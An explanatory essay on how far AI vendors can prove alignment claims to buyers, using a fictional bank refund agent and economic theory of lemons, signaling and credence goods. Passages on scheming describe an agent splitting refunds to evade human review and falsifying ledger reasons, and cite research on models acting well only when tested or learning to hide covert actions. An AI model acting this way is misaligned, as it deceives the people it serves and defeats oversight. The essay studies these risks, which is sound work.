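# Which alignment properties an AI seller can prove to a buyer, and which it cannot

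## What a buyer needs to know and what a seller can show

Businesses, public bodies and private individuals buy AI systems to do work for them and, increasingly, to act on their behalf by spending money, changing records and dealing with strangers. Besides the price and features, a buyer wants to know whether the system tells the truth, treats people fairly and pursues anything other than the job. These are alignment properties, meaning facts about whether an AI system does what its users and overseers intend. Sellers make claims about these properties, and buyers have to decide how far to believe them. Evidence is easy to get for some properties and almost impossible to get for others, and the properties that are easy to show may not be the important ones.

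Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to answer its customers and issue refunds. An agent is a program that uses a language model to write replies and take actions, such as crediting an account. The bank buys the agent from a vendor. The vendor pays to use a model that another company, the developer, trained.

The example is fictional, but not by much. BMO, a large Canadian bank, announced an agent for sorting out problems with credit card transactions on November 6, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026), though BMO designed it for its own employees to use. Letting software move money is the touchy part. A few weeks earlier several of the biggest US banks had drawn the same line for agents that customers bring along themselves: as PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) described it, such an agent may look at an account but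 may not move money on its own. The agent in the example does move money, so the bank has reason to read the vendor's promises closely. There are five:

- The agent is available 99.9% of the time.
- Nobody trains a model on the bank's customer data.
- The agent is not biased against groups that the law protects.
- It gives customers few false answers.
- It has no hidden aims.

Only the last three are strictly about alignment. Uptime is an engineering matter, and the data promise is about how companies behave. Banks ask for both, and both are useful comparisons.

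### Scheming and evaluation awareness

"Hidden aims" is a loose name for what researchers call scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend while appearing to cooperate. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents outside the laboratory, divides scheming into misalignment and covertness, and requires both. A system is misaligned if its goals differ from the intentions or interests of the people who develop or deploy it, and covert if it conceals activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight. If the bank's agent grants refunds too freely because its training rewarded contented customers, but logs every refund accurately, it is misaligned but not scheming, and the accountants will probably notice within the month. An agent that splits one large refund into three small ones to stay under the limit for human review, and records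 a false reason for each so that the ledger looks normal, is scheming.

In the talk *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, a researcher from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, listed what a model needs in order to scheme. It must have a goal and be able to pursue it coherently. It must understand that its developers did not intend the goal and would interfere if it pursued the goal openly. And it must conclude from this that it should work against them. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares such a model to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers their tracks so well that they look as lawful as an honest trader and better at the job. OpenAI also wrote, in September 2025, that it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly switch to seriously harmful scheming. So the vendor's fifth claim may well be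 true, but it is hard for the vendor to show that it is.

Part of that trouble is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not it says so. Some definitions also include the model's reaction. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), for example, uses the term for the capability to tell testing from deployment and adapt to the difference. It is useful to separate recognition from reaction because a model can recognize a test and still behave as it otherwise would. The dangerous case is a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software detected a laboratory emissions test. *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, cites the Volkswagen scandal as an example of how hard it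 is to verify even a narrow technology.

How often a model notices tests and how often it mentions them can also move in opposite directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's model Claude by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction, the older version, Opus 4.5, identified evaluations 12.5% of the time, and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. The rate at which the model brought up the subject unasked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests. The 45.5% figure may overstate how often the newer model noticed tests because, as the paper points out, a model that answers correctly when asked afterwards may not have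 had the thought at the time.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

Economists described the buyer's problem long before AI. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer discovers only through use. His *Advertising as Information* (1974) gives the style of a dress as an example of the first and the taste of canned tuna as an example of the second. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which remain expensive to judge even after purchase. Repairs are the standard example, and a taxi ride through an unfamiliar city is another. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a car owner whose car runs again but who cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small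 adjustment.

The price of the bank's agent, the speed of its replies in a demonstration and the languages it handles are search qualities. The share of conversations it passes to human staff is an experience quality, which the bank will know after a month or two. The accuracy of its answers can be a credence quality. Suppose a customer asks whether the bank will refund a fee for using a card abroad, and the agent politely but wrongly says it will not. The customer leaves without complaining, and the log shows a closed case. *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) argues that much of AI quality is like this, because users can usually observe price, interface and speed but often cannot judge reliability even after use.

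This distinction determines what a buyer can do about a dishonest seller. In Nelson's account, a buyer catches a lie about a search quality before paying, so the seller loses credibility and wastes time on someone who doesn't buy. If the lie is about an experience quality, the buyer's main remedy is the weaker one of not buying again. If it is about a credence quality, the buyer loses even that remedy, because a buyer who never notices the fault has no reason to stop buying. Economists worry that such markets will suffer adverse selection, in which better sellers leave because buyers cannot tell them from worse ones.

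The bank could still learn from experience whether the agent gives false answers, but it would be expensive. It could pay staff to go through 500 of the agent's conversations and compare each answer with the customer's account and the bank's own rules. I doubt that any amount of spending would reveal hidden aims, at least to a bank.

A buyer could not rule out hidden aims by rereading ordinary conversations, because an agent with an aim of its own may have had no occasion to act on it. The absence of hidden aims is therefore a hidden property, meaning that a buyer cannot check it before purchase or through ordinary use.

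### Three questions to put to a claim

Dulleck and Kerschbamer begin with a piece of everyday advice: if a mechanic says that your car needs a new part, ask for the old one in the trunk. A mechanic who replaced nothing has no old part to hand over. A customer who knows enough to inspect it can also see whether the repair was necessary. A seller's evidence about an AI system should work in the same way, and three questions help to find out whether it does:

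1. Can anyone state the property as something measurable?
2. Can someone other than the seller check it?
3. Would a worse product fail the check?

A property that earns a yes each time is demonstrable: the seller can give evidence that a worse product could not cheaply imitate.

"Fair" has no definite meaning until someone picks a quantity to measure, such as the gap in refund rates between men and women with the same complaint, and any such choice leaves out other senses of fairness. The economics paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats measurability as the central problem of advanced AI because, in MIT Sloan's summary, AI makes work cheap to produce but not to judge.

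A number that an independent laboratory has confirmed may not prove that a product is good, because a worse product could have the same number. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) shows how this can happen in a simulated market of good and bad AI systems. Each system has a measurable accuracy and a capacity to generalise, which depends on the quality of its data. Some of the bad systems are less accurate than the good ones. Others are exactly as accurate and only generalise less well, so an honest accuracy label does not expose them.

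Applied to the bank's five claims, the questions give this provisional sorting:

| Claim | Measurable? | Can an outsider check? | Would a worse product fail? | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% uptime | Yes | Yes, the bank itself | Yes | Demonstrable |
| No training on customer data | Yes, as a yes-or-no fact | Only with the companies' records | Only if the records are complete | Partly demonstrable, to an auditor |
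| No bias against protected groups | Once someone picks a measure | Yes, with matched test cases | Yes, on that measure, if the cases are realistic | Demonstrable for the chosen measure |
| Few false answers | Yes, as a rate | Yes, at a cost | Yes, for common errors | Demonstrable for common errors |
| No hidden aims | Only through a stand-in | In part | Not reliably | Hidden |

Uptime is easy to check. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month, and the bank can send the agent a message every minute and count how many go unanswered. The only question left is whether planned maintenance counts as an outage.

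To test for bias, the bank can submit the same refund request under names that suggest different backgrounds and compare the outcomes. To test for false answers, it can check a random sample of the agent's conversations, though this is likely to miss rare failures. If the agent gives ruinous advice once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 500 has about a 1 in 200 chance of including a case.

The data promise concerns a definite fact, but the agent's behaviour gives the bank little sign of whether the promise was kept, because a model that had learned from customers' letters might answer much like one that had not. The evidence is in the vendor's and developer's records, and whoever reads them has to be sure that no other records exist. Brundage asks that a company's statements about the use of its technology be both accurate and complete, and completeness is the harder of the two to prove.

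Hidden aims are measured indirectly. OpenAI and Apollo Research counted "covert actions", which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. A seller cannot use such counts to prove that its product has no hidden aims, because a worse product could score just as well. Training that makes scheming disappear from tests may have removed it or taught the model to conceal it better, and OpenAI concedes that the two look the same from the outside. A scheming agent that recognised the bank's trial as a trial could get excellent marks.

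### Who has to be convinced

What a buyer needs to know and what a seller can show both depend on the audience. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Patients who can judge a diagnosis, or live with someone who can, are harder to sell an operation to. AI sellers face at least four audiences that differ in how well they can judge a seller's claims.

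Consumers are the worst-placed buyers. They see the price and the speed, but few could use an audit report. Zhang and colleagues express the average advantage that users perceive in a more reliable but slower product as *λv* − *ℓ*, where *v* is what the added reliability is worth to a user, *ℓ* is the value lost to slowness, and *λ* is the share of users who can understand a certificate of the product's quality. With made-up figures, if reliability is worth $10, slowness takes away $3 and a quarter of users understand the certificate, the perceived advantage is $2.50 − $3, or minus 50 cents. The more reliable product therefore looks worse, although the certificate is truthful and the real advantage is $7.

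Business buyers such as the bank can run trials, keep logs and hire specialists, but they still see mostly what the product does and little of how the developer trained the model. The vendor did not train the model either and may not know much more, so when it gives assurance about hidden aims, it may only be repeating the developer's.

Expert assessors can be given access that the public lacks, such as to a model's internals, training records and staff. For its study with OpenAI, Apollo Research had rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning text that two models generate before they answer. It has since argued for deeper access, because models' awareness of being tested increasingly affects tests that look only at behaviour. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out levels of assurance for audits of leading developers and the access that auditors would need. Even experts cannot always reach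 a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model, because the model remarked on being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

A buyer also doesn't learn everything an assessor knows. Brundage suggests that neutral auditors could attest to a claim without passing on all the evidence behind it, which protects trade secrets. The bank then has to rely on the auditor's word, so it must decide whether the auditor is competent and independent.

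Governments buy AI systems too, but they are also responsible for external harm, which falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. They need to know more than a bank does, and they can compel disclosures that a bank would have to negotiate. Brundage argues that outsiders should be confident, among other things, that a developer will not accidentally cause a catastrophe, that its security will keep thieves from taking its technology and causing one, and that it is not planning deliberate harm. A trial of a refund agent provides no evidence on any of these points. Writing before the 2024 US election, Brundage judged that all pre-release testing so far had fallen far short of this standard.

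The four audiences would have especially different evidence about whether the data promise was kept. A regulator with legal powers might establish that nobody trained on the bank's records, and an assessor might confirm it from the developer's files. The bank would have the assessor's letter, and the customer whose complaints are in those records would probably have a privacy notice.

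## How sellers respond when buyers see only some qualities

A vendor that knows what a bank can check will consider this when deciding what to build, publish and charge. Between 1970 and 1991, economists developed a handful of models of how sellers behave in that position. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) credited two of them, George Akerlof and Michael Spence, with changing how economists understand markets.

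Most of the arithmetic uses one invented product. A seller can make it carefully, at a cost of 80, or carelessly, at a cost of 50, and the two versions look the same. The careful version is worth 100 to a buyer and the careless version 60. Careful work is worth doing because it leaves 20 for buyer and seller to share, while careless work leaves 10.

### Careful sellers leave

Suppose buyers know that a share *s* of the products is careful but cannot tell which ones. A product picked at random is then worth 100*s* + 60(1 − *s*) = 60 + 40*s* on average, and competition among buyers pushes the price up to that figure. If three quarters of the products are careful, the price is 90 and everybody sells. If half are, the price is 80 and careful sellers just cover their costs. If only 40% are, buyers offer 76, and careful sellers stop selling because they would lose 4 on every sale. Buyers can work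 out that only careless products remain, so they offer 60. Careless sellers still make a profit of 10 on each sale, but nobody makes the careful product, even though buyers would have paid more than its cost if they could recognise it.

This is a two-grade version of the argument about used cars in Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). With many grades, the result can be worse. In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value each car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only cars with a quality below 1 are for sale. Their average quality is ½, which is worth ¾ to a buyer. If the price drops to ¾, owners withdraw the best of these cars, and the rest are worth only 9/16 on average to a buyer. At every price, the cars for sale are worth less on average to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold, even though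 each one is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Akerlof's car owners are stuck with the cars they have, but an AI vendor chooses how careful to be, so the halfway mark in the first example is less safe than it looks. When the price is 90, a careful seller earns 10 and a careless one 40. If one of 100 sellers turns careless, it saves 30 on each product, while the average value, and with it the price, falls by only 0.40. Every careful seller has the same incentive. As Akerlof explains, when buyers judge by the average, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group and very little to the seller who provided it.

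### Why sellers disclose, and when they stop

The obvious solution for a careful seller is to prove that its product is careful. If proof is possible and cheap, economists expect nearly all sellers, not just the best, to reveal nearly everything.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, uses boxes of apples to explain why sellers reveal quality. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are in it. The seller may legally stay silent about the number but may not lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. A box without a label presumably has no apples. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with the label, the seller can do no better than to print the true number.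 This holds even if there is only one seller, who will never see the customer again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide any fact about a product but cannot misstate one. A sensible buyer assumes that any missing fact is unfavorable, so the salesman discloses everything. Autor (2004), in the lecture *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, describes this as roughly the reverse of the lemons result, because the good products now lower the price of the bad ones. In the example with the careful and careless products, a seller who proves care gets 100 and one who says nothing gets 60, whatever the share of careful sellers.

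When proof costs money, fewer sellers provide it. Autor imagines paintings that buyers value at one and a half times what their owners do, with an appraisal fee of $5,000. The fee is worth paying only for paintings that their owners value at $10,000 or more. Owners of cheaper paintings skip the appraisal and find no buyers.

The argument fails at its first step if buyers can't check sellers' claims. Anyone can print "at least 90 apples" on an empty box, so buyers learn nothing from the label, they have no reason to suspect a seller who says nothing, and the price goes back to 60 + 40*s*. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The claim is easy to make and hard to verify, because nobody has specified what "best" means. An AI vendor's claim that its agent has no hidden aims is also easy to make and hard to verify. Buyers can check a claim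 about uptime, so the theory predicts that good vendors will publish uptime figures voluntarily.

In the case between these extremes, a buyer can check what a seller reveals but not whether the seller has revealed everything. Milgrom points out that full disclosure depends on buyers being able to verify both. Suppose 80 of 100 sellers are careful, but half of the careful ones never ran the test that would prove it. Forty sellers show their results. The other 60 are 40 careful sellers and 20 careless ones, so their products are worth about 87 on average. A careless seller that withholds a bad test result can therefore charge 87 instead of 60. Similarly, an AI vendor that has published no test for scheming may have found something bad or may never have tested for it.

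Buyers also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts, fewer than the salesman has, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones. So if a vendor has 40 test results and a bank will read only five, the bank should expect to see the best five. If it assumes that the other 35 are no better than the worst of those five, it won't be fooled, but it will have learned much less than the vendor knows.

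When a quality is too expensive to verify, Grossman's remedy is for the seller to guarantee against something visible that happens more often to bad products, such as a breakdown. Suppose a careful seller's products break down 5% of the time and a careless seller's 30%, and each seller promises to pay 200 per breakdown. The promise costs the careful seller an average of 10 per sale and the careless one 60, which is more than the careless seller could gain by passing for careful. But both buyer and seller must be able to see the breakdown. The bank can't see it when an agent splits refunds and enters false reasons for them.

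### Signals that cost the worse seller more

The breakdown guarantee works because it is more expensive for sellers whose products break down more often. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) requires a cost difference of this kind for any signal to work, where a signal is something visible that a seller can choose to acquire. In the paper, the sellers are job applicants, and the employer can see their education but not their ability. Suppose less able workers produce 1 for the employer and able workers produce 2, and a unit of education costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units of education and 1 to everybody else. Less able workers won't get *y*\* units if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and able workers will if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* is between 1 and 2, so the employer is then correct to believe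 that workers with at least *y*\* units are able and the others are less able.

This example gives two reasons not to assume that signals are good deeds. Education sorts workers by productivity without making any of them more productive. And a requirement of 1.9 units sorts them no better than one of 1.1, though it places a greater burden on the able workers.

The condition is demanding for the invented product. A seller who passes for careful gets a price of 100 instead of 60, so the signal has to cost a careless seller more than 40. A careful seller makes only 20 at a price of 100, so it must cost a careful seller less than 20. If buyers took a badge as proof of care and it cost every seller 30, careless sellers would buy it, because they would make 20 with it and 10 without it. Careful sellers would lose 10 by buying it, so only careless sellers would have the badge.

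A safety pledge, such as a promise not to release a model that fails certain tests, is about equally easy for any developer to write, but keeping it costs some developers more than others. A developer whose models usually pass loses little by holding back the failures, while one whose models often fail may lose months of sales. So a pledge can satisfy Spence's condition, but only if outsiders would notice a breach and the developer can't withdraw the promise when it becomes inconvenient. A promise to release nothing until a named outside assessor has signed off is better in this respect than a promise to take safety seriously, which is too vague to break.

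Published safety research is a harder case. It costs money, in salaries and computing time, but that alone doesn't make it an informative signal. Spence notes that the cost of a signal can be related to one ability and not to another, so the signal may be informative for some jobs and useless for others. A technically strong developer can probably produce good safety papers at lower cost than a weak one, whether or not it applies the findings to its products. The papers would then be evidence of talent, and a buyer would be wrong to take them as evidence of care. Research in which a developer tests its own commercial models and publishes the embarrassing results is more promising, because publication does more harm to a developer with more to be embarrassed about. Even so, the developer chooses which results to publish and can still withhold others undetected. The size of these cost differences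 is guesswork, since buyers mostly don't know developers' costs.

### Two tasks, one of them hidden

The discussion so far has treated each product as either careful or careless. Real sellers divide their effort among many qualities, only some of which buyers can see. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants two things from a worker but can measure only one. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which it did not cover.

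In the model the worker puts effort *t*₁ into the visible task and *t*₂ into the hidden one. The employer pays a reward *α*₁ for each unit of measured performance on the visible task and can pay nothing for the hidden one. The worker does some hidden work anyway, out of professional pride for instance. The best reward for the employer and worker together is

*α*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r* · *σ*₁² · (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

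Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on the visible and the hidden task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task gets more tiring as the worker does more of it, and *C*₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes when the worker does more of the other. *r* measures the worker's dislike of risk, and *σ*₁² is the variance of the random error in the measurement.

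The numerator is the benefit of the extra visible work minus the value of the hidden work it displaces, because each extra unit of visible effort that the reward induces changes hidden effort by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units. The denominator is always at least 1, so luck and fear of risk shrink the reward towards zero without changing its sign.

Suppose a visible task is worth 10 per unit of effort, a hidden task is worth 30, and measurement is perfect, so the denominator is 1. If the tasks compete for the same hours, and each extra unit of visible work displaces half a unit of hidden work, the best reward for visible work is 10 − 15 = −5. The employer should then discourage the work it can measure. If the tasks draw on separate resources, *C*₁₂ is zero and the best reward is 10. If they help each other, and each extra unit of visible work adds half a unit of hidden work, the best reward is 25.

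An AI developer has limited engineers, computing time and weeks before a release, so raising a benchmark score leaves less of each for finding hidden aims. An employer who sees this problem can lower the reward, but no single AI buyer can do so on behalf of the others. The reward comes from thousands of buyers who each prefer the more accurate product at a given price. Even if the formula calls for a reward of −5, developers will respond to the 10 that customers pay.

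Holmström and Milgrom use the model to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include bonuses for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. The homeowner cannot measure attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would encourage the contractor to neglect it. Contracts for commercial buildings do include such bonuses, and Holmström and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality. They also recommend giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the tasks that are hard to measure to another. A developer could do this by giving the search for hidden aims to a team whose pay and promotion don't depend on benchmark scores. The team would then have no such incentive to neglect the search, but the developer could still cut its budget.

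### A model of AI providers

Zhang and colleagues combined several of these ideas in their model of AI as a credence good, which has two providers. Unlike Akerlof's owners, each provider chooses its quality by picking either an unreliable AI model or a reliable one that is slower and costs more to build and run. A provider with a reliable model can pay for certification, which is always truthful. The two providers then compete on price. The share of users who understand certificates starts at *λ*₀ and grows by *ρ* for each unit of certification that the provider buys.

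Building the reliable model pays for a provider whose rival is unreliable only if the fixed development cost is below a threshold:

*F*ᴴ = *kB*²/(2*D*) − *t*/2, where *B* = 3*t* − *c* − *ℓ* + *λ*₀*v* and *D* = 9*tk* − (*ρv*)²

As before, *v* is the value of reliability and *ℓ* is the loss from slowness. The extra running cost per user is *c*, and the cost of certification depends on *k*. The variable *t* measures how attached users are to a provider for reasons other than quality, such as a familiar interface.

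With the earlier made-up figures of $10 for reliability and $3 for slowness, and with *c* = 1, *t* = 3, *k* = 1 and *ρ* = 0.1, the threshold is about −$0.42 per user if a quarter of users understand certificates at the start. Neither provider would then sell the reliable model even if developing it were free, although society would be better off with one reliable provider at any development cost up to about $2.54 per user. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. If half the users understand certificates at the start, the threshold rises to about $0.42, which helps with cheap improvements. But the reliable model would then be worth having at development costs up to about $3.37 per user, and the market still wouldn't produce it at most of those costs.

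The preprint also covers the case where providers pay for some of the harm that unreliable models cause. This liability has an effect even if no user understands certificates. If a quarter of users do understand them, and being reliable saves a provider $2 of expected liability per user, the threshold rises from −$0.42 to about +$0.24.

The model uses no data, and its trap depends on the assumption that users benefit from reliability they failed to recognise, so it is best read as an account of how such a market could go wrong. It also favours certification by assuming that certificates are never false and always concern the quality that matters. A certificate that an AI has no hidden aims could be false and could concern the wrong quality.

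### A simulated market with real buyers

Akerlof's argument requires buyers to have a fair idea of how many products are bad. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people form an accurate estimate. The 330 participants, recruited online, each faced 30 small decisions about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

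The researchers varied the number of bad systems among the ten (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. Some saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which a third of the bad systems passed as easily as the good ones. A smaller group of 30, facing nine bad systems, also saw a label for data quality, which exposed every bad system. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time, so delegating to a system with a good accuracy label made sense with three or six bad systems and not with nine:

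| Bad systems among the ten | Chance that a system with a good accuracy label answers correctly | Extra coins per ten decisions with accuracy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 34% | 8.0, not distinguishable from zero |

Accuracy labels changed which systems people delegated to, but not how often they delegated. This was enough to offset almost all the damage from doubling the number of bad systems from three to six. With nine bad systems, accuracy labels barely helped, because three of the four systems that looked good were bad. In the same market, complete labels added 91.4 coins per ten decisions. People with complete labels could see which system was right nine times out of ten, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and so earned about a fifth less than they could have.

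Participants without labels overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not improve significantly with practice. If buyers made the first mistake in the example with the careful and careless products, believing that 40% of sellers are careful when 60% are, they would offer 76 instead of 84, and careful sellers would leave a market that could have supported them. If buyers made the opposite mistake, careful sellers would stay but buyers would overpay.

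The experiment tested only the buyers. Prices were fixed and no seller could improve, cheat or leave, so it is not evidence that adverse selection happens in AI markets. The participants were also amateurs playing for small sums, and a bank would presumably try harder. But bad systems were easier to detect than they would be in real life. A system that is right 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions does far worse than chance, and participants learned after every decision whether the answer had been correct, which is feedback that buyers of a system with hidden aims don't get.

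### When the prediction fails

Many markets work tolerably well even when buyers find the products hard to judge. Akerlof's original paper gave some reasons: guarantees, brand names, chains and licences. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. Klein and Leffler (1981) built a model on this idea in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. According to the summary in Rasmusen's *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (1989), prices in the model stay above the cost of an extra unit, so sellers keep quality high to protect their future profits.

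Reputation deters cheating better the sooner the buyer notices it. A careful seller who charges 100 and secretly turns careless gains an extra 30 on each sale. Once the buyer finds out, the seller can charge only 60 and earns 10 per sale instead of 20. If the buyer notices after one sale, the seller loses money by cheating as long as the buyer would have made more than three further purchases. If the buyer takes ten sales to notice, the seller has gained 300, and cheating loses money only if the buyer would have made more than 30 further purchases. With a credence quality the buyer may never notice, which is why Zhang and colleagues expect reputation to be a weak discipline on AI providers.

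Concealing a fault may put an AI seller's reputation at more risk than a garage's, because many customers use copies of the same model. If each of 1,000 business buyers has a 0.5% chance per year of discovering a concealed fault and telling the others, the chance that at least one does so within a year is above 99%. This calculation assumes that the buyers' chances are independent, which they would not be if the model concealed the fault from all of them in the same way.

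Expert intermediaries can also rescue a market. In Akerlof's account, a merchant who can recognise good cars and guarantee them can keep up to the whole difference between what owners would accept and what buyers would pay. In the example here that is 20 per careful product, which would pay for a fair amount of testing. Experts can also make signals less necessary. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) adds employers of varying expertise to Spence's job market and finds that some able workers skip the costly signal and go to employers who can recognise them without it. A careful AI vendor might likewise sell to banks with strong testing teams without making pledges. But an expert can only sell knowledge that tests or inspection provide, and it matters who pays the expert.

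The prediction fails most completely when the same work produces both the visible and the hidden quality. If cleaning up the training data makes a model both more accurate and less likely to falsify records, *C*₁₂ in the two-task formula is negative, and buyers who pay for accuracy also get some honesty, even though they can't check for it. If higher accuracy comes from training that rewards the model for answers that merely look right, paying for accuracy could make the model less honest.

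## What documents, contracts and process certificates establish

Before the bank signs anything, the vendor can send it a service agreement, a clause about customer data, an accountant's report, perhaps a certificate, a promise to cover copyright claims and a completed questionnaire. These documents are the easiest evidence for a seller to provide, but most of what they cover is how the companies run their business rather than what the agent does.

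### Uptime

A 99.9% uptime promise allows 43.2 minutes of outage a month, but contracts differ in what they count as an outage. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises 99.9% for Bedrock, a service through which companies rent AI models. Under the *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), AWS divides the month into five-minute intervals, calculates the share of the customer's requests in each interval that did not end in a server error, and averages the results. Google promises 99.5% for its Gemini models, which allows 216 minutes, and 95% for some that it designates for shorter availability, which allows 36 hours. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, the service counts as down only when more than 5% of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row.

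The two methods can give very different results for the same service. If 4% of requests fail all month, uptime is 96% by AWS's method and 100% by Google's. A service that failed completely for four minutes of every hour would be down for 48 hours a month but still have 100% uptime by Google's method. AWS's method counts an interval in which the customer sends no requests as fully available, so a vendor that switches to a backup model during an outage loses most of its claim.

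If uptime falls short, the customer gets a credit against future bills:

| Monthly uptime | AWS credit, as a share of the monthly bill | Google credit, as a share of the monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% to just under 99.9% | 10% | None |
| 99.0% to just under 99.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | 25% | 25% |
| Under 95.0% | 100% | 50% |

Customers have to claim the credit and send logs that show the errors. Both companies make this credit the only remedy for an outage. If the vendor pays AWS $20,000 a month and the service is down for three hours, uptime is about 99.6% and the vendor gets $2,000 off a later bill, whatever the outage cost the bank.

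Some developers charge extra for an availability commitment or don't offer one. OpenAI commits to 99.9% availability for its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a faster service that costs more than the standard one, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*. Anthropic offers only "best-effort availability" on its standard service and no longer sells the tier that aimed for 99.5%, according to its *Service tiers*.

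Anthropic publishes its uptime record and reported that business access to Claude was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) puts this at roughly 20 hours of disruption and describes it as substandard for business use. At 99.9% availability, the disruption would have lasted about two hours. Grossman's apple-box argument predicts that sellers will disclose figures like these, which customers can check.

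In the example, the vendor's product also stops working whenever the developer's model does. If the vendor's own software is up 99.9% of the time, the model is up 99.5%, and they fail independently, the agent is up about 99.4% of the time, which means more than four hours of outage a month. To keep its promise, the vendor needs a fallback model, and the bank can reasonably ask whether it has one.

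The service agreement defines uptime and sets the discount the bank gets if the service falls short, and the bank proves the shortfall with its own log. Neither the agreement nor the log measures the quality of the answers. AWS and Google both count only server errors, so an agent that responds without them has perfect uptime even if it tells every customer something false.

### Customer data and SOC 2 reports

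Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit the company from training models on its business customers' inputs or outputs. OpenAI promises in its services agreement not to use customers' content to develop or improve its services. Both promises have exceptions. For example, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to train on a customer's data if the customer switches on a setting that permits this.

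This exception matters to the bank because the developer's customer is the vendor. If the vendor switched on such a setting, the developer could train on complaints from the bank's customers without breaking its contract with the vendor. The bank therefore needs the vendor to promise that the setting is off, and preferably to show it the setting.

A contract clause gives a developer a reason to comply, but it doesn't let the customer check whether the developer does. The reason may not be very strong. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, a customer that discovered a breach could recover at most what it had paid over the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits. If the breach became public, the bad publicity would probably cost the developer far more.

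Business buyers usually ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report as evidence that a company does what it promises. A control is a rule or mechanism that a company uses to keep its operations in order, such as a requirement that a manager approve access to customer records. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) explains that an independent accounting firm examines the company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of time.

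Suppose the developer keeps customers' conversations in a separate store, and an engineer needs a manager's approval to copy anything out of it. For a Type 1 report, the accountants would check that this rule existed on a particular day and made sense. For a Type 2 report, they might pick 25 of the year's copying requests and look for a record of each approval. This is decent evidence for the data promise, but the sample includes only recorded requests, so it would miss an engineer who found a way to copy the data without making one.

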